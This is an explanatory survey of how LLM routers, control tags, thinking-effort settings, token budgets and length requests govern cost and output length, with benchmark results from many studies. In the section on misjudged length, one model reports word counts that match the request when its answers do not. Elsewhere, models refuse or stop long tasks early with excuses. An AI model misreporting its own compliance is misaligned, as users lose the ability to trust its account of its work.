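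BARP also learns from less information than Tryage, which needed every library model's loss on the training texts. BARP is trained only on how well the chosen model did, which is all an operator sees in ordinary use. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns what one slot machine pays but not what the others would have paid. The router therefore has to try different models often enough to learn which ones suit which prompts and weights.

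IPR, another router from 2025, takes a tolerance between 0 and 1. It predicts the quality of each candidate model's answer and selects the cheapest model whose predicted quality is close enough to the best. Suppose three models have predicted qualities of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.70 and cost 10, 3 and 1 cents. If, for simplicity, the tolerance is the loss of quality a user will accept, the router picks the first model at a tolerance of 0, the second at 0.05 and the third at 0.25.

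The tolerance sets the quality limit that Tryage's formula lacks, but the limit is only as reliable as the router's predictions. If the router overestimates the cheapest model's quality by 0.2 on a prompt, a user with a tolerance of 0.05 may get a much worse answer than that tolerance allows.

A router can also infer λ from what users do. In the example library from the previous section, the switch from the large model to the medium one came at a λ of about 0.086 on the harder prompt. A user who rejects the medium model's answer there and goes back to the large model probably has a λ below that value. If the same user keeps the medium model on the easier prompt, where the losses are 0.10 and 0.11, that suggests a λ above about 0.014. Together, the two choices suggest a λ between about 0.014 and 0.086, without the user having to state it.

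The GPT-5 router learned from behaviour of this kind, though OpenAI didn't describe it as estimating a weight for each person. Its training signals included when users switched models, how often they preferred one answer to another, and measured correctness. These signals are ambiguous. According to Gizmodo, frequent users complained about GPT-5's lack of personality, and switching models for that reason would have looked the same as switching to get a more capable one. Inferring preferences from behaviour also requires a history, so it can't help with a user's first prompt or with a preference that applies only that day.

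### A router that writes the constraint

R2-Router (2026) takes λ as an input alongside the query and chooses both a model and a length limit. It then writes the limit into the prompt as an instruction to the model, whereas other routers read a preference and only choose a model.

The cost of an answer depends on its length as well as on the model. If a large model costs five times as much per token as a small one, 100 tokens from the large model cost the same as 500 from the small one. A router that uses one fixed cost for each model would rule out the large model whenever its typical answer exceeded the budget. R2-Router can compare a short answer from the large model with a long answer from the small one. This requires predicting quality at several lengths for every model, which takes more training data than a single prediction per model.

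Its developers report state-of-the-art results at 4 to 5 times lower cost than existing routers. Part of that saving comes from shorter answers, an option the routers in the comparison didn't have, so better model choice doesn't explain all of it. Users may also care about length itself. A correct answer in 100 tokens can score full marks on a benchmark and still disappoint someone who wanted an explanation. The method also depends on how well models obey length limits.

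### Words or numbers

The main argument for putting the preference in the prompt is that it needs no special interface. Anyone who can type a prompt can add "use a cheap model", and the request works the same way in an email or a program with a single text box. Words can also express conditions that no slider offers, such as "use the small model unless the question concerns my taxes". A written request can also stay the same when menus change. ChatGPT's menu went from "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" to a slider with new names in about a year, and users could have kept writing the same sentence throughout, provided something still acted on it.

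A number is unambiguous, and the software can't confuse it with the task. If someone pastes in a colleague's email containing "think hard about this" and asks for a translation, a router that reads the whole prompt might mistake the phrase for a request for a reasoning model. Numbers are also easier to test, because a researcher can raise a tolerance in small steps and plot the cost and quality at each one, as Hari and Thomson did with λ.

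That precision is less useful to the person choosing the number, as with Tryage's λ. A menu of named models is easier to choose from, but users have to know what the names mean. Nguyen and colleagues' router takes "I want a cheaper model" in a separate field, so users can write in ordinary language without the request being confused with the task. The router still has to determine how much cheaper the model should be, and users can judge its choice only if the product shows which model answered and what it cost.

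## Tags learned in training, and the length of a model's thinking

A router acts on a preference before the answering model receives the prompt, whereas a control code is a tag that the answering model itself learned to follow in training. Developers of reasoning models now use these codes mainly to control how much a model thinks before answering. Models almost always follow tags they were trained on, but they are much less reliable when a prompt simply asks for a certain number of thinking tokens.

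### How a tag gets its meaning

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, describe a language model of the same name with 1.63 billion parameters. They trained it on 140 gigabytes of text from sources such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums, and put a code for the source at the start of every training sequence. An ordinary language model learns *p*(*x*), the probability of a text *x*. CTRL learns *p*(*x* | *c*), the probability of the text given the code *c*:

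*p*(*x* | *c*) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁, *c*).

Here *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the text, and ∏ multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens together. The code appears in every factor, so it can affect every word.

Nobody has to define a code for the model. Amazon reviews contain more ratings and more uses of the word "bought" than other texts, so a model that uses the code predicts the reviews better, which lowers its loss. If Keskar and colleagues had attached the codes at random, the codes would have carried no information, and the model would have learned to ignore them.

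In one example, CTRL continued the opening "A knife" under two codes. Under Horror, it wrote about a scream and a spider with burning tears. Under Reviews, it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well", followed by a rating of 4.0. The formula produces such differences by multiplying the probabilities of successive words. Suppose the next word, "is", has a probability of 0.3 under Reviews and 0.05 under Horror, and "sharp" after it has 0.2 and 0.02. The product is 0.06 under Reviews and 0.001 under Horror, so the phrase is 60 times as likely in a review.

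Codes for length are slightly older than CTRL. In *Controllable Abstractive Summarization* (2018), Fan, Grangier and Auli grouped the summaries in their training data by length and put a marker for the group before each article. A user could then get a shorter summary by choosing a different marker. NVIDIA's *SteerLM* (2023) used scores instead of markers. One model learned from human ratings to score answers on attributes such as quality, humour and toxicity. A second model learned to write answers from the prompt and those scores, so users could ask for high quality and little humour.

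A code that never occurred in training may still work if its parts are familiar. Some of CTRL's training texts began with their web addresses, and Keskar and colleagues found that an invented address could set the subject of the text or even its date. When they combined a code for a diet forum with codes for English and German, the model produced a coherent translation several lines long. The translation data consisted of single lines, and the longer layout came from the forum's posts. A handful of samples is too few to tell how often such combinations succeed.

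An entirely new symbol has an unpredictable effect, because training has never adjusted the model's internal representation of it. The effect of a number not seen in training is partly predictable. A model that has learned to respond to 1,000 and 2,000 may well treat 1,500 sensibly, but its training gives it less basis for handling 20,000.

### Switches typed into the prompt

Qwen3, a family of open models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, has two tags that turn thinking on and off. A user who adds "/no_think" to a message gets an answer without a thinking stage, and "/think" turns thinking back on.

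The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the larger models learned to follow such tags. The Qwen team first trained them to reason about mathematics, code and similar problems, then continued training on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. The model itself generated the examples with thinking, and the team filtered out poor ones. The examples without thinking covered a wide range of work, from translation to role-playing, and had "/no_think" in the prompt and an empty thinking block in the reply. Because thinking is the default, some of the thinking examples had no tag. In longer conversations the team inserted several tags at random, and the reply followed the last one.

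After this stage, Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 on the team's own test of switching, which also inserts tags at random into conversations. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and included a reward for obeying the tags. The score rose to 98.9. The finished model scored between 83 and 85 on IFEval, a standard test of written instructions that a program can check. The two tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests how much a model gains from training on one exact tag.

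The smaller Qwen3 models learned the switch by imitating the larger ones in both modes. Adding the switch may have slightly weakened the larger models. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition fell from 83.8% to 81.4% over the two stages that added and strengthened the switch, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 68.4% to 65.7%. The team suspects that the wider range of tasks in those stages caused the declines, and accepted them to get a more versatile model.

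Developers can also turn Qwen3's thinking off with a setting. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software then writes an empty thinking block at the start of the model's reply, and the model goes straight to the answer. With the typed tag, the model has to produce the empty block itself, and it occasionally fails to. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used a similar method, filling the thinking block with a sentence stating that thinking was finished. Under the same token limits, this gave a better balance of accuracy and length than real thinking did.

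Turning thinking off makes a model's output much shorter. *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that thinking raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 86.3% to 94.4%, but also raised its output from 899 to 4,904 tokens per problem. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B needed 744 tokens on average with thinking to match the accuracy it reached with 153 tokens without it.

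The benefit of thinking depends heavily on the task. The largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 with thinking and 40.1% without. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the scores were 92.7% and 89.2%, and on IFEval they were almost identical. In programming, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, found that thinking added 25 to 30 percentage points to Qwen3-32B's scores on competition problems but made no consistent difference to the seven models they tested on simpler functions. They also note that a model with thinking turned off may still write out some reasoning in the visible answer.

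### Effort levels

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have three levels of reasoning effort (low, medium and high) instead of an on/off switch. A developer sets the level by writing a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI says that it trained the models to use these levels and that a higher level lengthens their thinking on average, but it gives little other detail about the training.

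The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got right at each level. AIME 2025 is the following year's mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. In Tau-Bench Airline, the model uses tools to help an airline's customers.

| Test | 20b, low | 20b, medium | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, medium | 120b, high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025, without tools | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
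| GPQA Diamond, without tools | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 80.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Tau-Bench Airline | 32.0 | 42.6 | 38.0 | 42.6 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

On the mathematics competition, effort mattered far more than size. Raising the small model's effort from low to high added almost 55 percentage points, while replacing it with the large model at high effort added less than one. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, the two changes raised the score by about the same amount. On the airline tasks, though, the small model did worse at high effort than at medium.

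A user who types "[Flag: Smallest model]" to save money might get gpt-oss-20b at high effort, which thinks at length. The small model has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, while the large one has 116.8 billion and uses 5.1 billion. By that rough measure, the small model uses more computation than the large one once it writes about 1.4 times as many tokens. Tryage's size penalty would not account for this, because it counts all the parameters and ignores the length of the output.

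An effort level raises or lowers the amount of thinking relative to what the problem needs, so it doesn't correspond to any fixed length. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b used over 20,000 thinking tokens per problem on AIME. In *BiasTrace* (2026), which studied questions that can elicit social bias, gpt-oss-120b averaged 86 thinking tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. At least half of the low-effort answers had no thinking.

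Extra thinking also helps most on hard problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems and sorted them by how many people solved them. On the hardest third, the model got 69.2% right at high effort and 53.8% at low effort, but high effort did not help on the easiest third.

### From typed tags to settings

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Qwen3.5 dropped the typed switch, and developers have to turn thinking off through the programming interface. Doubleword, a company that hosts one of the Qwen3.5 models, tells customers to do this by setting a field in their request. It adds that the model doesn't support effort levels, so including one in a request has no effect.

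Effort settings have become common in other models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) covers 15 open models, six of which had one: the two gpt-oss models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GLM 5.2 and Inkling. The study ran the DeepSeek and GLM models at "high" and "max".

Inkling, from the company Thinking Machines, takes a number instead. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* allows any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The named levels include "low" at 0.3, "medium" at 0.6 and the default, "high", at 0.9. Other companies' interfaces may translate the same names into different numbers. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* also lists a "max" level, which is not on the developer's own list. Thinking Machines warns that a larger value generally encourages more reasoning but doesn't guarantee a longer or more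 accurate response.

A setting of this kind may still reach the model as text. In *S1Arena-MM* (November 2026), a comparison of models that handle images and video, an extra line in the prompt sets the effort of Qwen3.8-27B, and Google's Gemma 4 receives a flag for thinking. The prompt therefore still contains a control code, but the software writes it instead of the user. Pasted text can no longer turn thinking off by accident, but a user who has only a text box can't change the setting either.

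*S1Arena-MM* also shows that the tag can affect accuracy even when a model writes no thoughts. The researchers gave Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and a related Google model the prompt for thinking, followed by an empty thought. On images and video, the models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than with thinking turned off. A plausible explanation is that real thoughts followed the tag in training, so an empty thought after it was unfamiliar.

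### Asking for a number of tokens

A user can write "think for at most 256 tokens" in a prompt to any model, however it was trained. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested how well this works with two Qwen3 models on GSM8K. Both had learned to turn thinking on and off, but their training did not include numeric limits on thinking. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | Tokens requested | Thinking tokens used | Difference | Correct answers |
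|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Verma concludes that both models drifted towards a length determined by the problem, and that the request was only advisory. Quadrupling the requested length still lengthened Qwen3-8B's thinking by 70% and the other model's by 42%. Accuracy changed no more than it varied between runs.

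The prompts asked the models to keep their thinking under the stated number of tokens. Using 735 tokens out of an allowed 1,024 obeys that request, though Verma counts it as an error of 28%. If staying under the limit counts as obeying, Qwen3-8B complied on 84.3% of problems with the loosest limit but on only 17.5% with the tightest, which would have shortened its thinking the most.

The flat accuracy probably holds only for easy problems. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, tested TALE, a method that writes a token budget into the prompt, on harder mathematics. On problems where gpt-oss-120b used more than 10,000 thinking tokens without a budget, its accuracy was lower with the budget than with an ordinary prompt. The problems in Verma's test took a few hundred tokens, so there was little useful reasoning for a limit to remove.

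A prompted budget is more urgently needed in programming, where thinking can use up all of a model's output before it writes any code. Twist and colleagues allowed each model 32,000 tokens of output and found that some models failed this way. Qwen3-8B did so on an average of 21.4% of tasks. In 94% of such failures across all the models, the thinking repeated the same passage until it reached the limit.

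The researchers then added a request to use no more than 8,000 thinking tokens. Of the seven models, only OLMo3-7B responded strongly, going over the limit on 22% of tasks, down from 36%. Most of the others changed little, and OpenReason-7B got worse. A model stuck in a loop is especially unlikely to obey such a request, because it would first have to leave the loop.

Requests without a number had larger but less predictable effects. Asking for a brief look at inputs, outputs and edge cases, instead of step-by-step reasoning, cut Qwen3-8B's failures from 21.4% to 3.6% with similar accuracy. The same request and a request to be concise each lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points, although that model had rarely run out of tokens before. The request for 8,000 tokens left that model's accuracy almost unchanged.

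### Cutting the thinking off

A program outside the model can enforce a thinking budget. It counts the tokens and, at the limit, inserts the marker that ends the thinking. The model then answers from whatever it has written so far. The Qwen team's version also inserts a sentence, in the model's voice, saying that time is short and it must answer now. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the models never trained on interrupted thinking, but learned to answer from incomplete thinking as a by-product of learning both the thinking and non-thinking modes.

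Twist and colleagues cut off models' thinking at limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens, in steps of 4,000. Most models gained accuracy quickly over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off, but OpenReason-7B did best with no thinking. CodeReason-7B solved almost 20 percentage points more tasks with a moderate cut-off than with free thinking, because the cut-off got it to write its programs down. For Llama-R1-8B, tokens generated per correct answer fell from about 300,000 to 61,000. The researchers picked the best cut-off for each model after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance should expect somewhat smaller gains.

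The limit has to apply to the thinking alone. Many interfaces cap the whole output, so a thinking model can reach the cap before it answers. In *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3-8B solved 87.5% of GSM8K problems without thinking under a total cap of 256 tokens, but 18.0% with thinking, because 98.6% of its responses with thinking hit the cap. The 18.0% is generous, since the researchers searched the unfinished text for a number that might be the answer. Verma found 8.4% in a similar test.

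A limit on thinking length is close to necessary for some small models. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 that never stopped thinking on a noticeable share of prompts. Their benchmark scores were near zero without a limit, so Mellum2's developers set one of 32,000 tokens, a figure they call arbitrary.

On hard tasks, a limit on thinking can cut off reasoning that the model needs. *Sanzaru* (2026) has teams of models work on a simulated bomb, with each model given different information. Teams of Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of games with thinking off, 30.6% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% without a limit. The teams with limited thinking acted more often than those with thinking off, but also made slightly more wrong moves, 109 against 97.

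The loss is smaller when the limit is near the upper end of what a task requires. *Mid-Think* reports a method of budget control with a scale from 0 (no thinking) to 1 (full thinking). On MATH500, Qwen3-14B scored 91.6% at a setting of 0.3 and 93.6% at 0.6. At 0.6, it wrote about two thirds as many tokens as with full thinking and scored only 0.8 percentage points lower.

### Training a model to obey the number

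Developers can also make the number itself a learned tag, much as CTRL did with its sources. *CtrlCoT* (2026) collects several chains of reasoning for each problem, counts the tokens in each, and adds a request for approximately that many tokens to the prompt. A model trained on these prompts and chains learns what reasoning of a given length looks like.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning, which needs no ready-made examples of each length. They started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and some 40,000 mathematics problems, and added "Think for *n* tokens" to each prompt, with *n* drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. The model's reward for an answer was

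*r* = *k* − α|*n* − *m*|,

where *k* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *m* is the number of tokens in the output, and α, which sets the price of a miss, was 0.0003. A correct answer that missed the target by 500 tokens earned 0.85. A wrong answer of exactly the right length earned nothing, so correctness outweighed any miss of less than about 3,300 tokens.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as an upper limit. Its reward for a correct answer is α(*n* − *m*) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer gets nothing. A correct answer that uses exactly its budget gets 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, one that is 1,000 tokens shorter gets 0.8, and one that is 1,000 tokens over the limit still gets 0.2, so the limit is soft even in training. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual penalty because a sudden one would have given the model too little to learn from.

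They tested the exact version with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, then trained it for another 500 steps to see whether its control of length would improve. The table shows two measures of error, each as a percentage of the requested length: the distance between the average length and the request, and the root-mean-square error, which reflects how far individual answers are from the request.

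| Questions | Average, original | Individual, original | Average, more training | Individual, more training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning (GPQA and law-school admission questions) | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

Aggarwal and Welleck emphasise the figure of about 3%, but in that figure, answers that are too long offset answers that are too short. The second measure is more useful to a user with a single question, and it was about 18% for mathematics and 10% after the extra training.

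That is still much closer than the 69% overshoot and 28% undershoot in Verma's test, though the comparison is rough because the models differ and L1's count covers the whole output. Training removed most of the error on the kind of problem it used and less of it on other kinds. On MMLU, the largest errors came with the largest budgets, probably because knowledge questions rarely need 3,600 tokens of thinking. The untrained Qwen3 models also fell short of large requests.

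L1 lost little accuracy by following the requested length. The exact version scored about 1% below the same model given similar training without length targets, and L1-Max matched that model. Both did much better than s1, a method by Muennighoff and colleagues that cuts thinking off at the limit and inserts "Wait" to prolong it when it ends too soon. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was 20 to 25 percentage points higher than that of s1, which often stopped the model in the middle of a step. A forced cut-off seemed to work better in the programming tests because the limits there were larger and the model was often stuck in a loop when it was interrupted.

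One of Aggarwal and Welleck's examples shows how a small token budget can lead to a wrong answer. The problem asks for the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers, and the answer is 540. With 512 tokens, L1 used a sound method but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it did the sum correctly, checked the square root and got 540. Across many answers, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

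The Korean company Naver has used the same rewards in a larger model. According to its *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the prompts included the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens", with N taken from five values between 1,024 and 16,384. Training took about 300 steps with the exact target and another 100 with the upper limit. If a user asks for 3,000 tokens, the model must interpolate between two values it has learned, while a limit of 200 is below the range used in training.

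Nothing forces either model to stop at the requested length. A developer who needs a firm limit can put a target length in the prompt, so that the model fits its reasoning to it, and also set a cut-off slightly higher. If lengths were normally distributed around the target with a standard deviation of 10%, roughly what L1 achieved in mathematics after extra training, a cut-off 20% above the target would interrupt about 2% of answers.

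## How closely answers match a requested length

Most people who ask for a certain length mean the length of the answer, not of the thinking before it. A vague request such as "be brief" contains no number, so a tester can only check whether answers get shorter. A request for "at most 100 words" allows any length up to that limit. If the request is for "exactly 100 words", answers of 99 and 300 words both break it.

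### Why an exact count is hard

A chat model writes one token at a time and has no built-in word counter. To stop at 100 words, it has to work out from the text so far how many words it has written. The number of tokens is a poor guide because a long word may take several. The model also has to plan, since a sentence that starts at word 90 must finish the answer in ten words. A model that answers without thinking first can't go back and trim its answer, as a person can with a draft.

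Models usually handle small numbers well, so these aren't the main obstacle to matching a requested length. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that models asked to count the items in a list of up to 20 were almost always right. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model was correct 96% of the time, and the 9-billion-parameter model 100%. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), researchers asked for sentences of a given length ending in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Below 11 words, almost every sentence had the right length. At 24 words, the median error was still under four words.

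Length is harder to track in ordinary prose than in counting tasks. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tried to predict from a model's internal activity how much text it still had to write. On counting tasks, the predictions had 4% to 51% of the error from always guessing the median length. On ordinary questions and mathematics problems, they had 52% to 89% of that error. The internal activity of a model writing prose therefore carries some information about how much is left, but not much.

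### LIFEBench

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requested lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. Its 360 tasks covered question answering, summarising, reasoning and creative writing, half in English and half in Chinese, where it counted characters instead of words. Each task was given with ten lengths, and each length was set in turn as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum, for a total of 10,800 items.

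Their first measure, Length Deviation, is the error as a share of the request:

LD = (length written − length requested) / length requested.

Averages of this number can mislead. If the request is for 64 words, an empty answer has a deviation of −1 and an answer of 128 words has +1, so the average is a perfect 0. The second measure, Length Score, avoids this by turning each deviation into a score between 0 and 100. For exact targets, it is

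LS = 100 × *e*^(5 × LD) if the answer is too short, and

LS = 100 × *e*^(−2 × LD) if it is long enough or too long,

where *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a user asks for 256 words. An answer of 320 words has a deviation of +0.25 and scores about 61, while one of 192 words has a deviation of −0.25 and scores about 29. Zhang and colleagues penalise short answers more because a user can delete surplus text but would have to write what is missing. Someone filling in a form that accepts 256 words would prefer the opposite rule.

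The score gives partial credit for answers that miss the requested length, so it isn't the percentage of answers that hit it. A model that always wrote 14% too much would score about 75, as would one that always wrote 6% too little.

When a prompt sets a maximum length, every text within the limit scores 100, even a one-word reply to "write at most 512 words". The table gives the average scores of six of the models.

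| Model | Exact length | Ceiling | Minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 61.3 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.7 | 93.8 | 74.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.7 | 85.9 | 63.0 |

Twenty-three of the 26 models scored below 60 when asked for an exact length. Nineteen scored above 90 on maximum lengths, but only six did on minimum lengths, because many models stopped too early when the minimum was high.

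Scores fall steeply at long lengths, which the averages don't show. o3-mini scored 96.7 at 16 words, 66.9 at 4,096 and 16.7 at 8,192. GPT-4o scored 69.0 at 1,024 words, 16.5 at 2,048 and 1.6 at 8,192, where its answers missed the target by 86% on average. If all of those answers were too short, they averaged about 1,150 words. GPT-4o can produce 16,384 tokens, which is enough for 8,192 English words, so its output limit doesn't explain the shortfall. At 8,192 words, the models refused the task or stopped early with an excuse in more than 10% of their answers overall.

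Models also match a requested length less closely when the input is long. Nineteen models scored lowest on summaries, whose source texts ran to 10,000 words or more. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues cut some of the same texts to different lengths and asked models to continue them. As the input grew, 21 models did markedly worse.

### Newer models

All 26 models in LIFEBench date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) has more recent results on maximum lengths, though only for one kind of task. Each of its 20 models had to read ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and write a planning brief of at most 3,000 words. The table shows how seven of them handled the limit.

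| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Average words | Shortest to longest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 30 | 2,392 | 2,111 to 2,826 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 of 30 | 3,034 | 2,503 to 3,517 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 of 30 | 3,315 | 2,703 to 4,429 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 |
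| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 | 4,326 to 6,940 |

Across all 20 models, 289 of 660 briefs (44%) broke the limit, and only seven models always stayed within it. Models did better on the ceilings tested in 2025, but those were much easier to meet. Many of LIFEBench's questions, such as how to use the programming tool Git effectively, don't call for thousands of words, so a model can meet a high ceiling without shortening its answer. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave no limit, GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words, so it had to cut them by two thirds to comply.

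GPT-6 Astra also stayed well under the limit, using about 78% of the allowed words on average. That suits someone with a firm limit, but a user who wanted a full 3,000 words would have been several hundred short. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 always stayed within the limit, while the larger Opus 5 nearly always exceeded it, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily follow length limits better. The researchers cut every brief at 3,000 words before grading it. Muse Spark still received the highest grade for content, although the cut removed the endings of most of its briefs.

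For approximate targets, *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reports average deviations from the requested length of 7.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 8.1% for GPT-5 mini and 11.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. The software asked for another attempt when the length was off, averaging about two attempts per passage, so a user who sends a single prompt should expect larger errors.

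Models often miss exact word counts even in very short answers. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to answer simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The 11 models in the main analysis did so 49.5% of the time. Most misses were small, with an average error of 0.71 words. The models that wrote nearly perfect 10-word sentences about telescopes had an easier task because they could choose what to say, while an answer to a question must contain certain facts.

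GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off in this test, which probably lowered its score. A model that reasons first can draft an answer, count the words and revise it before the user sees anything. Zhang and colleagues read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning and found that the model did this. The method helped somewhat with a 16-word target but failed with long targets, where counting a draft word by word takes a great deal of text.

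### Misjudged length

A model can miss a target length because it plans badly or because it miscounts what it has written. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues told each model to state its word count at the end of its answer. Models tended to write too many words and report too few when the target was short, and to do the reverse when it was long. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported counts that matched the request even when its answers didn't, as if it had complied.

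Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested the same ability on finished texts. Three small open models wrote 1,000 summaries of US government reports, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens. Each model then estimated the length of its own summaries. As the summaries got longer, both the estimates and the match to the targets got worse. Llama-3.1-8B estimated length and met targets better in words than in tokens. This is good evidence that poor counting contributes to poor length control, although a text that is hard to count may also be hard to plan.

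To fix this, Xiao and colleagues count for the model. Each time the model finishes a sentence, a program pauses it, counts the text so far and inserts a short tag with the total. The prompt explains what the tag means. The model then continues with the count in its context and can wrap up or add detail as needed. Unlike the cut-offs that enforce a thinking budget, the tag doesn't force the model to stop.

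The next table shows the effect on summaries and short biographies with targets from 100 to 400 words. The error is the average number of words by which answers miss the target, and a "near hit" is an answer within 10 words of the target.

| Task | Model | Error, no count | Error, with count | Near hits, no count | Near hits, with count |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries | Qwen3-4B | 70.74 | 31.96 | 8.3% | 38.5% |
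| Summaries | Qwen3-8B | 60.61 | 21.23 | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Summaries | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.83 | 16.22 | 14.3% | 43.2% |
| Biographies | Qwen3-4B | 27.66 | 19.37 | 29.8% | 52.0% |
| Biographies | Qwen3-8B | 55.11 | 9.22 | 8.6% | 73.7% |
| Biographies | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.72 | 21.96 | 10.2% | 45.2% |

With the count, the average length error in Qwen3-8B's summaries fell from about 24% of the average target to about 8%. Another language model scored the summaries' quality almost the same without the count (4.95) as with it (4.93).

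The count didn't always help. When the target was in tokens, Qwen3-4B's average error rose slightly on summaries and from 80 to 93 tokens on biographies, even though more of its answers came close to the target. On general questions, the models sometimes filled the requested length but gave worse answers. Xiao and colleagues reduced that problem by training the models further on answers that contained the counts.

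The position of the tags matters too. An earlier method, Markergen, also inserts counts inside sentences. In Xiao and colleagues' version of it, Qwen3-8B's summaries were 42 words off target and scored 4.62 for quality, and the method used about five times as many tokens. Xiao and colleagues suspect that mid-sentence counts disrupt the writing.

A user can approximate the remedy without special software. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes a prompt by Xie and Lee that makes the model write a countdown as it goes. This improved strict compliance, but the user has to delete the numbers afterward. A model that can run code could instead check the length of its finished draft and revise it.

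### The wording of a limit

Zhan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the same request works equally well in different words. They kept the questions and the target lengths fixed and changed only the sentence that stated the target. The table shows how often the 11 models hit the exact count in one set of runs. N is the target number.

| Wording | Exact count met |
|---|---:|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.2% |
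| "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | 36.9% |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" | 34.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 27.9% |
| "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N" | 25.2% |
| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% |

All five people who read the first two wordings agreed that both require exactly N words, yet the models' results differed by 12 percentage points. Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain the difference, because "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain request, while a positive sentence with the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", did badly. In a test with nine of the models, compliance was 36.7% for that sentence and 54.9% for the plain request.

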